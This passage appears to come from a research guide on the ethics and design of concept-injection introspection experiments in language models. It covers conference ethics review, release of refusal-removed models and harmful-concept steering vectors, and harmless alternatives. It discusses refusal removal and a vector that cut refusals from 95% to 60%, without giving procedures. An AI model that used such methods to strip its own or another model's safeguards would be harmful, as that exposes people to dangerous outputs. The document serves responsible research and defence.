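Other questions on the checklist encourage openness. NeurIPS asks whether a paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results, and whether its code and data are public. Authors can answer no to either and give a reason, but NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a no to the first unfavorably. It accepts alternatives to a full release, such as a hosted model or access for registered users, as long as other researchers have a way to verify the results. The two researchers could therefore withhold their weights and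 vectors without breaking any rule.

A reviewer with a serious concern can tick a box on the review form, such as "safety and security". Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), these boxes are only for concerns that would justify rejection if true. A reviewer who merely thinks the vectors should be gated has to say so in the ordinary review, and the authors decide whether to do it.

Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, who read up to five papers each. Their role is advisory, according to the call for volunteers from NeurIPS (2026). They recommend changes, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, take the advice into account. Only the program chairs, who select the papers, can reject one purely on ethical grounds. NeurIPS says this is rare and that in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's published status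 later, but people keep any files they have already downloaded.

Area chairs can also act without an ethics review when a problem is obvious. In the handbook's example, an area chair may ask for a revision or recommend rejection if a paper does not discuss the dual-use implications of its method.

However, NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, so they may never see the risky part of a submission. The paper can report only harmless rates while the supplementary file contains the vectors. NeurIPS allows 100 MB for that file, enough for more than 9,000 vectors from Gemma3-27B.

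### How the other conferences differ

At ICML, a second large machine-learning conference, *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but not to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. Even if refusal removal is described as a general-purpose method, its misuse is hardly speculative when thousands of uncensored models are online. ICML (2026) also lets ordinary reviewers count ethics in the score. It gives incompletely addressed ethical considerations as an example of a reason for a 2 out of 6, and unaddressed ones can justify a 1.

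ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes its ethics statement optional and limits it to one page. Authors must still follow a code of ethics, and reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review.

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences. Its ethics chairs first decide which flagged papers need a full ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) says that a "huge majority" of flags arrived with no justification, and that many others only pointed out a missing section. It also says that a sensitive topic alone is not enough reason to give a dataset a full review.

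Ethics reviewers at ACL Rolling Review look for a risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field, according to its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*. This keeps reviewers from imposing their personal standards, but it also means that a practice can become acceptable because researchers keep repeating it. Code for removing refusals might have looked unusual in 2023. Several teams have since published such code, so a reviewer could reasonably consider it normal, even though it would now work on more capable models.

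Reviewers can still ask for a lot. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* include a sample review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code. A conference can also accept a paper on condition that its authors make changes, and then check that they did.

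USENIX Security, a computer security conference, requires the most writing about ethics. Under its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), every paper must include an ethics appendix of up to one page, and authors must attest that their plans for after publication are ethical. Reviewers evaluate the ethics of every submission, whether or not anyone has flagged it. The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate.

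The usual method is a *stakeholder analysis*, in which authors list everyone the research could affect and consider the harms and benefits for each. USENIX Security (2025) advises them to look beyond the obvious people, and its examples of harm include exposure to disturbing content. For the invented study, the list would include people who read the harmful transcripts, people whom users of the released model might harm, the model's developer, and researchers who want to check the result. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors often write weak ethics sections because they don't realise what their work might lead to. Listing specific people may help them foresee those effects.

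USENIX also puts more pressure on authors to release their artifacts. Reviewers must have access to them at submission, and acceptance then depends on those artifacts being public. A team that gives reviewers its uncensored weights as a courtesy could therefore have to publish them. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, the conference withdraws its acceptance if promised artifacts are not public in time. Authors may withhold an artifact if they explain why, for example to prevent attackers from using a method before defences exist. The invented study would probably be outside the scope of USENIX Security, which wants machine-learning papers to matter for the security of computer systems, but a paper presenting refusal removal as an attack might fit.

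| Conference | What authors must provide | How a concern arises | What the conference can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A 16-question checklist | A reviewer or area chair flags the paper | Recommend changes, reject the paper or later revoke its status |
| ICML | A discussion of directly associated risks | A reviewer flags the paper or lowers the score | Reject the paper |
| ICLR | Nothing beyond following the code, as the statement is optional | A reviewer flags the paper | Reject the paper |
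| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist that covers risks | A reviewer or editor flags the paper, then ethics chairs screen it | Make acceptance conditional on changes, or reject the paper |
| USENIX | Appendices on ethics and on artifacts | Reviewers evaluate the ethics of every paper | Reject the paper, or insist on artifacts the authors promised |

### How often review changes anything

ACL reports that about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review, each by a single reviewer, though its recruiting formula would supply enough reviewers for only 2% to 3%. ACL asks chairs to record how many papers they flag, review, accept conditionally and reject on ethical grounds, but these totals seldom become public. NeurIPS rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds in 2020, the first year it ran an ethics review.

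These numbers may be low because most machine-learning papers pose little risk, because authors behave better when they expect a review, or because reviewers miss problems. The totals alone don't distinguish between these explanations. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security conferences, notes that ethics procedures there have had limited empirical validation. At NeurIPS, authors decide whether to publish the ethics review of their accepted paper, so researchers have few cases to learn from.

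### Public before anyone has reviewed it

The main weakness of conference review is that it can finish after the work is already public. NeurIPS and USENIX both allow authors to post a preprint before or during review. For ICML 2026, submissions were due on 28 January, reviewing ran from 12 February to 12 March, and authors learned the decision on 30 April. If the two researchers had uploaded their weights on the day of the submission deadline, anyone could have downloaded them for six weeks before the reviews were due and for three months before the decision.

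Anonymous review makes an earlier release harder to notice. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to search for the authors' identities and tells them not to look for preprints. A reviewer who follows these rules cannot find out whether the uncensored weights are already online, and might suggest safeguards for files that thousands of people already have.

The hosting site could step in during those months. Hugging Face's content rules target material such as malware and sexual content involving children, but they don't prohibit removing a model's refusals. Uploaders can require people to request access to their files, and can approve those requests automatically or one by one. The researchers would have to turn this on themselves, and automatic approval would do little more than collect names.

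Funders can review a project before it has anything to release. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI, and its reviewers can add requirements to the grant. Stanford University went further with its Ethics and Society Review, which covers harms to society that an ordinary ethics board would not consider. Applicants to a Stanford AI funding programme had to describe the risks of their project and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then commented, sometimes over more than one round, and the programme released the money only after the review was complete.

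Bernstein, Levi and colleagues reported the first results in 2021. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and there was no comparison group. The changed designs may also have been only slightly safer.

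Reviewers who assess a project before it is funded can't know what it will find. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections and only then discovered that this weakened refusals. A panel reading their proposal might not have thought to ask about that. It is probably best to hold a short review before funding and another before anything goes online, when the reviewer can look at the files. The second review could take an afternoon, and a funder could make it a condition of the grant. That condition wouldn't cover researchers who pay for their own computing time, which costs very little for many of these studies.

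### Could the experiment wrong the model?

These reviews all concern harm to people. When Tagliabue, Dung and Berg injected a direction for pain into language models, they also raised the possibility of harm to the models. The NeurIPS review form has boxes for human subjects, privacy, discrimination and the environment, but none for harm to models.

The injection would wrong the model only if the model can have experiences, the vector causes a bad one rather than just making the model process the topic of pain, and the experiment lacks a good enough justification. Few researchers would claim to know whether the model can have experiences, and it may be just as hard to tell whether the vector causes a bad one.

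Butlin and Lappas address this uncertainty in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They argue that organisations developing advanced AI need a policy even if they don't study consciousness, because they might create a conscious system by accident. They propose five principles:

- Research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems and to understand the benefits and risks of such systems.
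- Organisations should develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims, and only with effective ways to minimise suffering.
- They should proceed in phases, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
- They should share knowledge with the public, other researchers and authorities, but not information that would enable irresponsible people to create conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm.
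- They should avoid overconfident claims about consciousness and acknowledge the uncertainty.

The principle on sharing knowledge is hard to apply to a pain vector. If the vector causes suffering, publishing it lets anyone cause that suffering on their own computer, unobserved and as often as they like. That would be a reason to withhold it even if it couldn't be used to harm people. But outsiders used the released files to check the button experiment more strictly, and found the effect less impressive. If the original team had withheld everything, readers would now have a less accurate picture of whether the models were in anything like pain.

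Sceptics think this work can't wrong the models because the models aren't conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a body to regulate, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. On his view, a pain vector doesn't hurt a language model, just as a simulated storm doesn't make a computer wet. Others hold that a computer could be conscious in principle but doubt that current models are. A model trained on human writing would learn to represent pain whether or not it felt any, because people often write about pain.

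These experiments give the sceptics some support. The steered models did not seem to seek relief, and when Ferrara asked them what had changed, their answers almost never mentioned pain. Neither result is conclusive, since an animal can suffer without being able to report it. But if the strongest behavioural evidence weakens under better controls, researchers should put less weight on it.

Precautions would take the two researchers almost no effort, so they are worth taking even without much confidence that models can suffer. A team can decide in advance how many pain trials it needs, use the lowest strength that gives a clear effect, and leave pain out if another concept would answer the question equally well. Abandoning research on pain-like states would be a far greater sacrifice, because that research is also how anyone would discover that models were suffering.

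### A worked review

Suppose the two researchers submit their paper. They report that removing refusals raised the detection rate from 35% to 60%, and that the altered model gave no false alarms in 300 control trials. A reviewer could ask them the following questions. Both the study and the answers are invented.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you need an uncensored model? | "Refusals interfere with introspection." | "We first tried seven prompts on the ordinary model, and none raised detection above 38%. We report both models at every strength." |
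| What have you already put online? | "We will follow best practice when we publish." | "A preprint and the analysis code. Nobody outside the team has the weights or the harmful-concept vectors." |
| What would each file add to what people can already do? | "Uncensored models are widely available." | "Two uncensored versions of this same model are public, so our weights would add little. Chemists wrote the texts behind our poisoning vector, and we know of no substitute." |
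| Do the harmful-concept vectors weaken refusals? | "They represent concepts and have nothing to do with refusals." | "We added and subtracted each one in the ordinary model. One cut refusals from 95% to 60%, so we are withholding it and its source texts." |
| How can a reader check your rates? | "Data are available on reasonable request." | "We publish the verdict for every trial and a commitment to the withheld files. A named researcher at another university has rerun a sample." |
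| Why do you report compliance with harmful requests? | "To show that our uncensored model is the best available." | "We needed only to confirm that refusals had fallen, so we give one overall figure." |
| Could any injected state be bad for the model? | "It's only a program." | "We had planned to include pain, but deception tests the same mechanism, so we dropped it." |

Authors may well be right that uncensored models already exist, but that doesn't justify releasing harmful-concept vectors. The reviewer should ask the authors to name the closest public substitute for each file. If they can't name one, they need a better reason to release that file.

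The question about refusals can change the decision most, and the authors can answer it in an afternoon with public test requests. A reviewer should ask for this test even if the authors plan to withhold the vectors but publish the texts used to make them.

Under blind review, the reviewer can't look up what is already online, so the authors have to tell them. If the weights are public, the reviewer can ask the authors to gate access. This might stop a few later users, but the reviewer should not treat it as undoing the release. If nothing is public yet, the reviewer can ask for a specific change, such as leaving the poisoning vector and its source texts out of the repository.

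Most of the poor answers call for a revision. Under NeurIPS's rules, an ethics flag would make sense if the authors insisted on publishing the poisoning vector without testing it or explaining why its release was safe. The reviewer should then describe the file and the harm in a sentence or two, so the ethics reviewer knows which file to open.

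## How can the mechanism be tested with harmless concepts only?

Justifying an uncensored model to a reviewer doesn't justify using harmful concepts, because a team can use either without the other. Macar and colleagues injected words like "bread" into an uncensored model, and another team could inject "poisoning" into an ordinary one. A team has no dangerous vectors to withhold if it uses harmless concepts, and no dangerous weights to withhold if it uses an ordinary model.

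Researchers have already learned a lot about the mechanism without uncensored models or harmful-concept vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection mostly by injecting everyday words into the ordinary chat version of Gemma3-27B. When the team reset up to 200 of the features behind the model's default "no" to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The uncensored model was useful for the narrower question of whether refusals hide some of the model's ability.

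### Everyday words

Lindsey chose his 50 words at random, including "origami", "volcanoes" and "milk". Macar and colleagues kept those 50 and added 450 more, spread over 20 categories. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, including the original 50. All three teams made their vectors in much the same way as the "bread" vector described earlier, so a new team can compute its own from a word list. If the list includes Lindsey's 50 words, the new team can also compare its rates with those of the earlier teams.

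Someone should still read the word list before calling it harmless. Lindsey's 50 words include "blood", and his longer lists of people and abstract nouns include Joseph Stalin, "evil" and "betrayal". None of these would help anyone do harm, but a team that promises to avoid disturbing concepts would have to drop a few.

The choice of words strongly affects the results. Gemma3-27B detected 55 of the 500 words at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them. It did well on vivid things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, but never detected "irony", "karma" or "pillows". Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice". If a team finds that a model detects 40% of everyday injections and 20% of harmful ones, the gap may have nothing to do with the danger of the concepts, because the harmful words might be rarer or more abstract.

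Matching reduces this problem. For each word on one list, the team picks a partner for the other list that is similar in several ways:

- **Frequency, concreteness and pleasantness.** Psychologists have published ratings of these for thousands of English words, and Lederman and Mahowald used them to analyse their concepts. When a model named the wrong concept, its guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant. A list full of such words would therefore score better on naming through lucky guesses, especially if it included "apple".
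- **Number of tokens.** The model reads some words as one token and others as several. Of the 500 words, 81 had no single-token form.
- **Vector length.** The 500 vectors had an average length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At the same injection strength, a vector one standard deviation above the average gives a push about 50% larger than one that far below it. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes the difference. (Length was only weakly related to detection in Gemma3-27B, so this may not change much.)
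- **Garbled answers.** Some vectors make the model incoherent sooner than others. If the team discards garbled answers, it should report how many each list lost.

Pleasantness is the hardest property to match, because most harmful concepts are unpleasant. "Toothache" and "mildew" are better matches for "poisoning" than "bread" is, because they are unpleasant without being dangerous. A team could test harmless words like these before making any harmful vectors. If the model detects "toothache" much less often than "bread", unpleasantness may be enough to explain a low detection rate for harmful concepts.

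### Teaching a model to hide something harmless

An ordinary chat model is unlikely to suppress the word "bread", so everyday words are a weak test of suppression. Researchers can create a stronger test by training a model to suppress a harmless concept.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a harmless secret in *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appeared in neither the training examples nor the prompt, so the model had to work it out from the hints it learned to give. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They knew the word, so they could check every answer, and publishing such a model raises little concern.

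A team could also train a model to decline a harmless topic, such as gardening. This is closer to an ordinary refusal, because the model knows about the topic but won't discuss it. The team could then remove the refusal, or try to detect what the model knows despite it, and publish everything. The main doubt is whether a refusal learned in a short course of extra training works like those a company builds in over a much longer one. If it is shallower, a method that defeats it may fail on the company's refusals.

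Politically censored topics avoid that doubt, because a developer has already trained the model to hold back. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) maps the topics that several models decline to discuss. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, showed patterns consistent with training to follow official positions. The American company Perplexity had released a version retrained to answer such questions, so researchers can compare the model before and after retraining. The retrained model was mostly uncensored, but a compressed copy of it gave some of the old answers again.

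Asking a model about a banned protest can get someone into trouble, even though it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A researcher or paid grader who lives under the government concerned may face risks that a colleague abroad doesn't. Prompts about dissidents can expose living people, and a model may invent accusations against them. The team must also decide which answers count as true, which is easy for the date of an event but much harder for its causes. If the team studies only Chinese models, readers may conclude that only Chinese developers shape political answers. A team should therefore use only well-documented events, leave out private individuals, and ask someone who knows the country to read the prompts.

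### Revealing the ability while leaving refusals in place

At least four other methods can replace the uncensored model for finding an ability that a model's answers hide, and none requires removing refusals.

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt that detection is possible. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tried this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and nine concepts, including cats, bread, fear and music. They injected a concept while the model read the start of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting answers.

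Without background information, an injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. The researchers then added a short document explaining how a model's earlier states can affect its later ones and quoting the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Results from the other prompts make it doubtful that accurate information explains the improvement. The researchers scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, which averages the model's success on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. When the prompt described the injection correctly, the model scored 70% with the document and at most 57% with texts about gardening, the history of psychology and other subjects. That gap suggests that accurate information helped, but the document helped even more,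 raising the score to 84%, when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. When the prompt asked only a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model scored 68% without any document and 84% with a page of meaningless filler. The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection, since a concept that is still active could produce a "yes" by itself.

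The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because its false positive rate rose to 97%. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy with the document. A team that uses this method therefore has to test each prompt on each model, with enough trials without injection to detect when a model answers yes whether or not a concept was injected.

Without changing the prompt, a team can also use the logit lens to look for a "yes" that doesn't appear in the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the signal appear at around layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in two larger models. This method doesn't change the model, and it takes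 far less work than collecting thousands of answers to estimate a small change.

However, an internal leaning is weaker evidence than a report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the injected concept may still be affecting the later layers without the model having detected any change. A disturbance may also shift uncertain answers. In their tests of the final answer, injections shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but shifted those to some commonly misunderstood questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Control questions should therefore include some that the model answers with low confidence, because a stable answer to an easy question shows only that the injection can't overturn a confident answer.

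Macar and colleagues trained their always-on bias vector on 400 everyday words, using 8,000 examples, half with an injection and half without. They trained it to make the model report an injection and name the word when there was one, and deny an injection when there wasn't. On 100 other words, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the word by 54.7 points.

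The results suggest that the vector mainly amplifies something already present in the model rather than teaching it the task. The vector is the same for every word, so it can't contain the answers to the 100 new ones. It also helped when the team injected concepts at later layers than the one used in training, and the layers that mattered for detection stayed much the same. But the vector also makes the model more assertive and generally more likely to say "yes", so the size of the gain is a poor estimate of what the ordinary model can detect.

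Preference training teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the same question. Macar and colleagues wrote about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the other gave a standard denial. In another set, the preferred answer claimed only that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling. They trained five models this way.

At an injection strength of 2, the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate was larger in the careful version than in the original for all five models. The direct version also widened the gap in every model except Ministral-8B. Gains were largest in Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B. Preference pairs that rewarded emotional language raised detection but also sharply increased false positives, and pairs that rewarded cautious wording had no effect. Models trained to copy the preferred answers without seeing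 the rejected ones often claimed injections indiscriminately. The gains seem to depend on learning to prefer an affirmation over a denial.

| Method | Best evidence that it works | False positives | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | "Yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after injection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.8% there, 97% in Llama-3.3-70B | Inaccurate prompts and filler sometimes work as well |
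| Internal leaning | "Yes" came close to 100% in late layers, then dropped | Need their own control trials | The concept may persist without the model noticing it |
| Bias vector | Detection rose by 74.7 points on 100 new words in Gemma3-27B | None found | Training may have taught part of the task |
| Preference training | Detection improved in all five models with the careful pairs | Near zero with the affirming pairs | The model may have learned a new way of talking about itself |

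The figures come from different models and injection methods, so they don't show which method is best. What each method produces matters more to a team deciding where to start. The prompt and the internal leaning don't produce an altered model, so a team can try both in a few days and publish everything. The bias vector and preference training each produce an artifact that the team has to check.

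Preference training is the closest substitute for refusal removal, and it is more targeted. Refusal removal weakens a model's denial of inner states along with its refusals of dangerous requests, whereas the affirming pairs target only the denial. If detection rises after training on these pairs, the team has more direct evidence that the denial was hiding it, without needing a model that complies with dangerous requests.

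To find out where the ability comes from, a team can also compare public versions of the same model. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released copies from several stages of its training. After the model had learned to copy example answers, its false positive rate was 11.5 points higher than its detection rate. After the preference stage that followed, its detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false positive rate. Macar and colleagues repeated the preference stage themselves with 5,000 pairs, and detection led by 14.4 points. The lead was 11.5 points when they left out the safety examples and 3.8 when they used only those examples. In this model, the ability doesn't depend on learning to refuse. OLMo also gained the least from refusal removal, so the result may not hold for Gemma.

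### What stays sensitive

A study that injects only harmless concepts can still require harmful material. In their experiment with refusals removed, Macar and colleagues injected ordinary words such as "bread", but they needed harmful requests to find the refusal direction and to check that refusals had fallen. Another model graded the answers for harm, so the team had to generate some harmful text.

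The alternatives reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. To check that the bias vector had not weakened Gemma's safeguards, the team ran 500 prompts that people had written to trick chatbots. A team running such a check can use public prompts, have a program record whether the model refused, and delete the answers, so that it has no new prompts or transcripts to withhold.

A program tested only on harmless concepts, such as "garlic", will also compute a vector for a nerve agent if someone changes the word. A team with a better method than simple averaging therefore can't call the method safe just because the examples were harmless.

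### A worked fallback plan

The two researchers in the earlier example wanted to know whether refusals hide detections. Suppose their mentor rejects both the uncensored model and the 20 harmful concepts. Their fallback hypothesis is that teaching a model to decline a topic makes it less likely to report injected concepts from that topic. They expect the detection rate to fall from 40% to 30%. The study and its numbers are invented.

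The test uses eight everyday topics, such as cooking, gardening, weather and furniture, with 45 words for each, or 360 in all. It also uses two copies of an open chat model. Copy A is trained to decline the first four topics, and copy B is trained to decline the other four, so every word belongs to a declined topic in one copy and an allowed topic in the other. Comparing results for the same word across the two copies removes the need for matched word lists, and it also cancels out any general advantage one copy has at detection. The test repeats this with three such pairs because any single training run can give odd results.

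The researchers count an answer as a detection if the model claims to notice an injection, even if it doesn't name the word. They record answers such as "I can't discuss gardening" separately. Such an answer doesn't claim a detection, but it shows that the injected concept affected the answer, because nobody had mentioned gardening. Counting it as an ordinary miss would understate the model's awareness.

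**Controls.** They run:

- 300 trials without injection in each copy, with varied wording. If they see no false positives, the true rate is probably below 1%. They also test the trial numbers in their prompts, because Macar and colleagues found that writing "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report apples.
- Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less often than real concepts. Even at a high strength, it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.
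- Unrelated questions whose answer is no, including some that the model finds difficult, and the question of whether *another* model has received an injection.
- A copy trained on the same questions with ordinary helpful answers, to show what extra training does by itself.
- Some trials in which the injection stops before the answer begins. Lederman and Mahowald found that models named the concept far less often in such trials, because the vector was no longer pushing them to say the word.

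**Sample size.** To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent trials in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For rates of 30% and 40%, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 trials per group.

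Repeated trials of one word, like repeats of one prompt, are not independent. The *intraclass correlation* measures this dependence as the share of variation between trials that comes from the choice of word. Macar and colleagues' two groups of words had detection rates of 66.1% and 8.8%, and that gap by itself implies a correlation of about 0.35. The true figure is probably higher because words also vary within each group. With m trials per word, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.35.

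| Trials per word | Words needed per group | Total trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 170 | 850 |
| 10 | 147 | 1,470 |
| 100 | 126 | 12,600 |

These numbers apply when the two groups contain different words. The researchers would need about 124 words per group however many times they repeated each word, so two lists of 50 words could not reliably distinguish 30% from 40%. The 360 words in the plan would be enough with a single trial each, and comparing each word with itself adds a margin. The researchers run five trials per word in each copy anyway, because the effect may differ between topics and there are only eight topics. They calculate error bars by resampling whole topics and report each topic separately.

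Suppose reported detection falls by 10 points for the declined topics. The researchers can check the model's internal leaning toward "yes". If it is as strong as for allowed topics, the model probably still detects the injection but does not report it. If it is weaker, the training may have damaged detection itself. They can also train a bias vector on words from outside the eight topics and see whether it closes the gap.

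**The rule for harmful concepts.** Before running anything, the researchers write down when they would consider injecting harmful concepts, and they give their mentor a dated copy. They will do so only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The harmless experiment worked. The false positive rate was below 2%, and the 95% interval for the drop in detection excludes zero.
2. Unpleasant but safe words, such as "toothache", have left the question open.
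3. They can name a decision that depends on the answer, such as whether a developer should trust a model's account of itself during a dangerous request.
4. They need no more than 20 concepts, can make the vectors from ordinary words instead of expert texts, and can use a model whose refusals are intact.
5. Someone outside the project has seen the harmless results and agrees in writing.

If the interval instead rules out a drop of 10 points or more, the researchers stop. If it is too wide to tell, they add more topics. Without this part of the rule, they could use a disappointing result from a harmless experiment to justify a riskier one, since they could always say that the effect might appear with more dangerous words.

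Testing only harmless concepts could make researchers miss an effect that exists only for harmful ones. Anyone with a specific reason to expect such an effect should argue for testing it directly, so that a reviewer can judge the argument before anyone makes the harmful-concept vectors. To justify using an uncensored model, researchers would have to show that the four alternatives had failed or given conflicting answers, even if they had a good argument for testing harmful concepts.

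## Do results from harmless concepts hold for harmful ones?

The two researchers could publish everything from their fallback study, but a developer might still want to know whether a model would detect an injection of "deception" or "nerve agent". Results for everyday words can show this only if detection is similar across concepts, but it varies enormously even among everyday words.

### How the choice of words moves the rate

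The two groups into which Macar and colleagues divided their 500 words show how much a word list can affect a headline rate. The cut-off was a detection rate of 32%, which put 242 words in the often-detected group (66.1% on average) and 258 in the rarely detected one (8.8%). If a share s of the list comes from the often-detected group, then:

expected detection rate = s × 66.1% + (1 − s) × 8.8%

For the full list, s is 242/500, or 0.484, which gives 36.5%. That is close to the 38.2% the team reports for all 500 words. (The group averages come from a separate experiment in the same paper.) For a list of 20 words, the formula gives:

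| Often-detected words among the 20 | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 37.5% |
| 15 | 51.8% |
| 20 | 66.1% |

The model, prompt and injection strength are the same in every row. Replacing one rarely detected word with an often-detected one raises the rate by almost 3 points. If a team drew two lists of 20 words at random from these, the lists' expected detection rates would differ by more than about 18 points roughly one time in 20. So if a model detected 20 harmful concepts 15 points less often than 20 everyday ones, the choice of words could explain the gap.

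A team could correct for this if it could predict a word's detection rate in advance. Macar and colleagues tested three predictors on words they had held back for testing. The simplest is how far a word's vector points along the line from the average vector of rarely detected words to the average vector of often-detected words. It explains 31% of the variation in detection rates. The whole vector explains 44%, and the activity of 4,500 internal features in the layers after the injection explains 62%.

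None of these predictors helps a team that wants to avoid harmful concepts. The first two require the harmful vector, and the third requires injecting it, which would let the team measure the detection rate directly. The researchers also tested the predictors only on everyday words, so nobody knows how well they would work on weapons.

The two groups seem to differ partly in factual content. Prompts about coding, science and concrete objects score high on it, while abstract concepts and questions about the model's identity score low. If that pattern extends to harmful concepts, a model might detect "nerve agent" more often than "deception". This is a guess, but if it is right, a single detection rate for "harmful concepts" would be hard to interpret.

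The same line is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.09, so refusals probably don't explain why the model detects garlic but misses silk. But a chat model has no reason to refuse to talk about garlic or silk, so this is weak evidence about concepts it would refuse to discuss.

Results for a single word also depend on the experiment, so a rate for one harmless word in one study is a poor guide even to the same word in another. Gemma3-27B detected "bread" in 91% of trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a list of nine, and measured which answer it favored near the end of the network. It almost never identified "bread". It identified "death", the grimmest concept on the list, 89% of the time under one prompt and 6% under another. The two studies' results for "bread" aren't directly comparable,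 because choosing from a list is a different task from noticing an injection.

### Pain, sadness and everyday topics in the same models

Ferrara provides a closer comparison, because he tested distressing states and everyday topics in some of the same models. His main experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, and both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with and without the adapter that removes trained denial of feelings. He injected pain, sadness, fear and three random vectors at four doses, where the dose is the size of the push relative to the model's normal activations:

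dose = length of (α · v) / average length of h

The doses were 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and 0.6 roughly matches the one that Tagliabue and colleagues used.

Each model answered 120 neutral tasks with the vector active while it processed the task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked whether anything had changed, with the vector off for both the question and the report. The model could still attend to the altered activations from earlier. It chose among pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. He worded the question three ways, one of which didn't mention an intervention and only asked how the model felt.

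He compared these reports with those from *sham* runs, in which he injected nothing, and with the two earlier controls: random vectors about as disruptive as the pain vector, and reports based only on the altered text.

The text-only control matters because an altered answer can reveal the injection. In a later experiment, Llama chose the injected topic over an alternative in 88% to 97% of trials at the two higher doses. It did equally well from the text alone, because its answers were about the ocean or bread.

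Across 88,200 reports, the models almost never named an injected emotion unless the text alone had led them to it. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the pain vector. Without the adapter, it answered "nothing" in all 17,640 of its reports. Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials under one wording at the highest dose, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone.

The models still contained the information, since the classifier mentioned earlier could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy just before the model reported. Its balanced accuracy on the text-only runs was 58% to 77%.

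The models were silent about sadness and fear as well as pain, so this experiment does not show that they are especially silent about pain. It also included no everyday topics.

Ferrara then kept the vector active while the models generated their reports. At a dose of 0.6, pain was named in 1.9% of reports from one set-up and in none from the other four. At a dose of 1.5, Qwen2.5-32B's reports named pain 2.2% of the time without the adapter and 3.9% with it.

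At that dose, Llama reported pain in itself 37.8% of the time. In a control with the same injection, it also judged that 38.3% of neutral passages by someone else expressed pain. The first figure therefore doesn't count as a success, because the vector was affecting Llama's judgement of any text, including its reports about itself. Results were somewhat better for sadness and fear, which models named more often in themselves than in the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

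Ferrara also tested everyday concepts in the smaller models: joy, anger, calm, ocean, bread and music. For one measure, Ferrara gave the model eleven possible answers and recorded which one gained the most probability from the injection, beyond what the text explained. If the gains were random, each answer would come first in about 9% of tasks. Ferrara counted a result as a trace only if the correct answer came first significantly more often than that and gained more on average than the other concepts.

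| Injected concept | Highest share of tasks in which its own answer gained most, where the result counted as a trace |
|---|---|
| Calm | 55.0% |
| Joy | 35.8% |
| Ocean | 34.2% |
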